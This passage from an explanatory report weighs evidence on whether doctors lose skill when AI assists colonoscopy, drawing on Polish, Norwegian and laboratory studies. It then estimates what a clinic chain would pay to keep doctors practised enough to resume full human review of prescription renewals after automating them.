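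The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the increased workload could explain the result. He also questioned whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

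*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Another reason for caution is that doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved before it was introduced. Chance could explain this gap, but we would also expect it if busier doctors or different patients had lowered detection with or without the AI.

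A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they gave it up. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

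This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and any effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, reviewers would recover, but nobody has measured how quickly. A clinic needs them most in the first days after a fault.

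The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study at one centre that also found no decline in unaided examinations, although the study team included developers of the AI. Budzyń and colleagues have since called their own study "hypothesis-generating".

Laboratory experiments suggest that how people use AI affects how well they perform without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people let an AI assistant do less of their thinking when it gave them feedback on how they were using it. Getting them to perform better afterwards than people who had never had AI remained difficult.

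None of these studies quite matches the case of a doctor whose clinic has ended review. The Polish and Norwegian doctors kept doing colonoscopies, but a doctor who no longer checks renewals may get no practice. Newly qualified doctors may never have learned to check them. The loss could be larger than in these studies. It could also be small, because doctors use much of the same knowledge when they write new prescriptions.

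### What it costs to keep reviewers ready

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well doctors do with and without it. For a clinic that has ended review, this would mean having doctors regularly check renewals, including some with planted errors, and measuring whether they still catch the same share of errors.

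Suppose a chain of clinics renews a million prescriptions a year, each check takes two minutes, and a doctor costs €100 an hour. Full review would cost about €3.3 million a year. Checking a 10% sample would cost about €330,000 and occupy two full-time doctors. But if the chain kept only those two doctors and a fault forced it to restore full review, they could check about 270 of the 2,700 renewals that arrive each day. After a week, about 17,000 patients would be waiting.

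The chain could instead spread the sample over 100 doctors, who would each spend about 33 hours a year on it. Ten hours of practice with planted errors for each doctor would add €100,000. The total of about €430,000 is 13% of the cost of full review, so the chain would keep most of the saving. A vendor that advertises the whole €3.3 million as a saving is leaving out this cost. In an emergency, each doctor would have to spend more than six hours a week on renewals, and their other patients would wait longer.

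The chain can reduce the disruption by deciding in advance what to check first. If high-risk drugs make up 10% of its renewals, the doctors who normally check the sample could check all of those renewals from the first day. Patients on safer drugs could get a short supply in the meantime.

A practice with a single doctor has nobody to call back if it needs to restore human review. It could share reviewers with other practices or pay a service to keep some on call. If having reviewers on standby costs more than the review, the practice should keep the review.
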